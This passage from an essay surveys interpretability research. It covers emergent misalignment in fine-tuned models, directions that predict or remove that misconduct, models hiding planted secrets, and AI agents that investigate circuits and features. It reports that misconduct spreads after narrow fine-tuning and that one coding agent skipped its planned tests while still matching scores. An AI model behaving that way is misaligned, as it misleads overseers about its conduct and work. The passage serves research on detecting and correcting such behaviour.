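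Li and colleagues propose a different rule, based on the distance between the original model's activations for a prompt and its average activations for the fine-tuning data. The greater this distance, the less the fine-tuned model misbehaved on that prompt. The relation held in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The researchers averaged the prompts in small groups and reported the result from the best layer in each case, so the relation is probably weaker for single prompts. The rule also held for the insecure-code models, but it failed for small changes of wording. Adding a few random tokens to a question could greatly change how much a model misbehaved, and distance hardly predicted which additions would do so.

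The misconduct may also be harder to reverse than first reported. The OpenAI team almost eliminated it in GPT-4o with 35 training steps on correct answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) initially saw an equally fast recovery in a Qwen2.5 model trained on risky financial advice, and the recovered model resisted a second round of bad training. But their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They did not retest GPT-4o, so its recovery may be genuine. They also looked for the sudden turn in the fine-tuned weights that earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misconduct, and found it in the first round of training but not in later ones.

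### Models trained separately

Transfer is easiest between fine-tuned copies of one model, because they share nearly all their weights. The universality hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues list among the field's core hypotheses, is the much broader claim that separately trained networks come to contain similar features and circuits. Research on emergent misalignment has so far provided little support for it. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that the 2025 work on a shared direction used only Qwen2.5 models.

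Separately trained models are harder even to compare than fine-tuned copies of one model, where each head or direction has an obvious counterpart in the other copies. Swapping the two hidden units of the two-input network, along with their weights, would leave every output unchanged but make "the first unit raises the output" false. Researchers therefore have to match the parts of separately trained models by what they do. When Franco and colleagues compared models in this way, the indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small varied mainly with the order of the names, whereas those in Pythia-160M varied mainly with the surface wording. Checking both orders of the names, as the GPT-2 result suggests, would therefore miss most of the variation in Pythia.

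### Stating how far a claim reaches

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers could anticipate many of these failures if they stated their claims more exactly. In their view, a claim should specify the quantity it is about (the estimand) and the class of interventions that would measure it. It should also list the rival explanations that the evidence leaves open. They compare these explanations to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

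In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, researchers found that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported. They similarly argue, against a purely pragmatic approach, that success on a proxy task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail on the real goal.

The shared misalignment direction is an example. The intervention is to remove a direction computed from another fine-tuned model, and the quantity is the change in the model's rate of misaligned answers. At least two explanations fit the results from models trained on bad advice: the direction could represent misconduct in general, or only misconduct in the role of an adviser. Testing more models trained on advice would not distinguish them, because the direction would carry over under either explanation. Testing a model trained on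 code can distinguish them, and removing the direction from one raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 15.28%. This is strong evidence against the general explanation for directions computed in this way.

This doesn't rule out every general cause. In GPT-4o, suppressing the toxic persona feature reduced misconduct both in models trained on insecure code and in those trained on bad advice. GPT-4o may differ from Olmo-3.1, or the difference in results may come from the method. A mean difference mixes misconduct with everything else that distinguishes the two sets of answers, including their format, while a sparse autoencoder may separate misconduct from the rest. Repeating the OpenAI team's procedure on Olmo-3.1 would help decide between these explanations.

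## Whether AI agents can turn case studies into a procedure

When a finding doesn't carry over to a new case, as happened with the shared misalignment direction in Olmo-3.1, someone has to investigate that case from the start. An AI agent could do this instead of a person, using a language model to propose hypotheses about a behaviour, run experiments to test them, and revise the ones that fail. People who hold this intermediate position accept that no formula finds the main causes, but think one agent could investigate any behaviour in any network. This would be a different kind of general procedure, because the instructions for running the agent would stay the same and the agent would supply the judgement each case needs. Chenhao Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field "a dream problem for research agents", because its experiments run entirely on a computer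 and can test causal claims directly.

### Finding causes by editing prompts

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that comes close to such a procedure. It collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. One investigation costs about $1–2.

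In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. In 26 of 30 responses, the model said that randomNum(10, 2) returns 2 to 9, when it actually returns 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The agent concluded that the model had relied on names that suggest a range instead of working through the arithmetic.

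Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured effects of the edits, but expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or to leave out important causes. In this case, renaming the parameters clearly matters, but a dozen edits aren't enough to show that nothing else in the prompt matters as much.

### An agent that explains circuits

Other agents look inside the network. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built one called HyVE. It receives a circuit that someone has already found and a few examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It can read files and run Python code, and it has a library of functions for inspecting attention and activations, ablating parts and patching them. HyVE works through the circuit one part at a time:

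1. It plans what to measure, writes and runs the code, and summarises the results.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the part does.
3. It plans an intervention, states which results would support or refute the hypothesis, runs the experiment and decides.
4. If the hypothesis fails, it returns to step 2 with a record of the failed claim. After three rounds without success, it keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation and moves on.
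5. Once it has covered every part, it assigns each one of five general roles, describes what each does, and infers the task that the whole circuit performs.

One of the test networks outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so the letters c, x, a give 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The agent observed that an MLP's output was a different size for "x" than for other letters, and guessed that the MLP detects "x". To test this, it planned to swap the MLP's activations between the two kinds of letter. If the guess is right, the network's outputs should change as if the letters had been swapped.

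Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small transformers built to follow known programs, with 163 parts to explain. The table shows the percentage results for four language models running the agent.

| Language model | Roles correct | Quality of descriptions | Tasks identified | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 46 | 63 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79 | 58 | 75 | 93 |
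| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 59 | 83 | 80 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67 | 25 | 25 | 62 |

The results in the first column are less impressive than they look, because giving every part the most common role would be right 44% of the time. In a sample that Khan and colleagues checked by hand, the three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code, but its tests often checked only part of the hypothesis.

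Without HyVE's fixed steps, the agent often skipped the tests. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running the same Claude model. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. Yet it identified as many tasks as HyVE did, so a score based only on final answers would not have revealed the skipped tests.

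They also tried HyVE on a ten-part circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. With Claude, it described eight parts correctly and two partly correctly. With Gemini, it got seven wrong, often because it assumed that a part was a cause of the answer if the answer could be read from it. Researchers who rely on probes risk the same mistake.

### Features that respond and features that steer

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested whether agents can find the right candidate in a large catalogue. The agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese or job postings, and searches 131,072 sparse autoencoder features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. It writes test texts, and a tool reports which features they activate and how strongly. The agent decides when to stop and submits one feature, which the benchmark scores on new texts and prompts:

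activation score = 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1)

steering score = 100 × (T_feature − T_control) / 4

Negative scores count as 0. The AUROC measures how well the feature separates texts that express the concept from texts that don't. T is a language model's rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly Gemma's replies express the concept. The control is no steering or steering in a random direction, whichever gets the higher rating.

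Ten agents each attempted 20 concepts three times. The best activation score was 92.91, close to the 98.92 for features that human experts chose. The best steering score was 31.47, well below the 57.75 for the experts' features.

The steering gap probably overstates how much worse the agents' judgement was. Their tool measured activations but couldn't steer, so they had to choose a feature without testing its effect, whereas some of the experts' features came from a public list of features for steering. The two features for "green" suggested that the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to what it does, and this result confirms that on a larger scale. Agents that could steer while they searched might do much better.

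The agents also misread measurements they did have. When looking for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in three languages, then submitted a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). The same model was careful when looking for a cat feature. It tested a promising candidate on "Copycat killer", found that the feature responded to the letters "cat", and rejected it. A procedure that depends on an agent's judgement will be unreliable if that judgement varies so much between similar tasks.

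These results may soon be out of date. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2. In SAEScientist-Bench, overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with an index of general ability, so newer models will probably do better.

### Tools that put activations into words

Agents might also improve with better tools, such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles (2025)* reports strong results on models with planted secrets, but warns that the oracles' answers can be unreliable and their confidence poorly calibrated. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training in four ways to reduce vague and invented answers, but the oracles' capabilities improved only marginally.

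Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments to test whether such tools help an agent explain behaviour that nobody planted. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated the probability that a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. It first used the conversation alone, then added one of three tools: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (the Anthropic method that describes activations in words) or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied, and they didn't improve the predictions of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either. The researchers had helped to develop two of the three tools, which makes the result more credible.

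The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. For edits that changed behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. A planted secret is easier to find because it shows up as a concept absent from the conversation, whereas the cause of natural behaviour is often in the prompt, where the agent can read it without a tool. Even success with planted behaviour may not mean much, since *The Model Organism Lottery (2026)* reports that such results depend strongly on how researchers trained the behaviour into the model.

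The negative result covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and steering because an agent could have used them to approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also tested only behaviour that a prompt edit can explain. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and a prompt edit may not be able to settle that. The tools could still be useful for such questions, but their answers would be harder to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read (2026)* describes oracles that became unable to report a hidden word after further training on activations from the model that was hiding it. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

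### How to tell whether an agent is right

One way to evaluate an agent is to check whether it reaches the same conclusions as published research. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, testing an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits that people had already explained. The agent seemed competitive with the human experts. But it did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one step.

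They found several reasons to distrust comparing agents' explanations with human ones. The human explanations were sometimes doubtful. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word, but in 150 ordinary texts the previous word received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head more accurately would score lower. Comparing final explanations also does not measure how well the agent investigated.

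The agent may also have known some of the answers already. When asked, Claude could list the heads in the indirect-object circuit and their functions from memory, although during the investigation it never mentioned recognising the task. To test whether the agent used the experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with scrambled ones. Accuracy fell sharply only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. The agent was therefore using the evidence, but its good performance at lower levels of scrambling could have come from memory or from patterns that survived the scrambling.

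The proposed remedy is a score that needs no human explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. An agent's grouping of heads gets a high score if swaps within groups change the output less than swaps between groups. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the experts' grouping scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28. The score only tests how the heads are grouped, so an agent could score well and still misdescribe what they do.

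Khan and colleagues avoid memorised answers by using networks whose explanations are known but unpublished, although these networks are simpler than real language models. CHIVE's experiments use a third approach, scoring predictions about interventions against the results of carrying them out. This approach best fits the interventionist definition of a cause, because the score depends on an intervention's effect, however the agent words its explanation.

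Scores can still overstate how well an agent has done when it revises its work to improve them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that tests each explanation of a feature on 12 texts that should activate it and 12 similar texts that should not. The agent revises the explanation where it scores worst, and stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the best explanation no longer changes. A revised explanation scored higher than the original for 64–83% of features, depending on the language model. But each original was compared with up to four revised explanations, so a revised one would score highest up to 80% of the time even if all were equally good.

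Barez and colleagues add that human investigators make somewhat independent mistakes, while an agent can repeat the same mistake in every case. They recommend that experts check a random sample of the explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the automatic checks flagged.

### Whether a reliable agent would refute the philosophers

Hempel argued that no mechanical procedure leads from observations to suitable hypotheses, but an agent is a computer program, and if its random choices are fixed in advance, it always produces the same hypothesis from the same evidence. CHIVE's agent came up with the idea of testing the parameter names, which nobody had listed as a variable, much as Semmelweis came up with the idea of contaminated hands. If an agent could reliably do this across many cases, people would have a general procedure in practice, even if nobody could write down the rules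 it had learned.

A critic can answer that this still relies on human judgement, because language models learn from human writing which variables people find useful, and people still set up the investigation. Karvonen and colleagues decided that CHIVE should look for unexpected behaviour and that the candidate causes should be parts of the prompt. Another agent might choose different variables, and the network being studied might not determine which choice was better. The agent's choice would also be hard to justify, because the agent runs on a neural network too, and explaining why it preferred one contrast to another would require a further investigation.

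A reliable agent would refute the claim that a person has to investigate each case from scratch. The main cause of a behaviour could still depend on what the behaviour is compared with. Even a perfect agent would need a comparison to say whether the test environment or the model's dispositions were the main cause of the security incidents Anthropic disclosed.

Much would also depend on how well agents check their hypotheses, which is where HyVE most often failed. Passing a test is not enough if nobody has considered the rival explanation. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in 2023 explained the algorithm that small networks learn for certain operations in algebra. In 2024, other researchers argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed an alternative. A third team showed in 2025 that both explanations were incomplete. An agent that stops when its hypothesis passes its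 own test could have stopped at the 2023 explanation.
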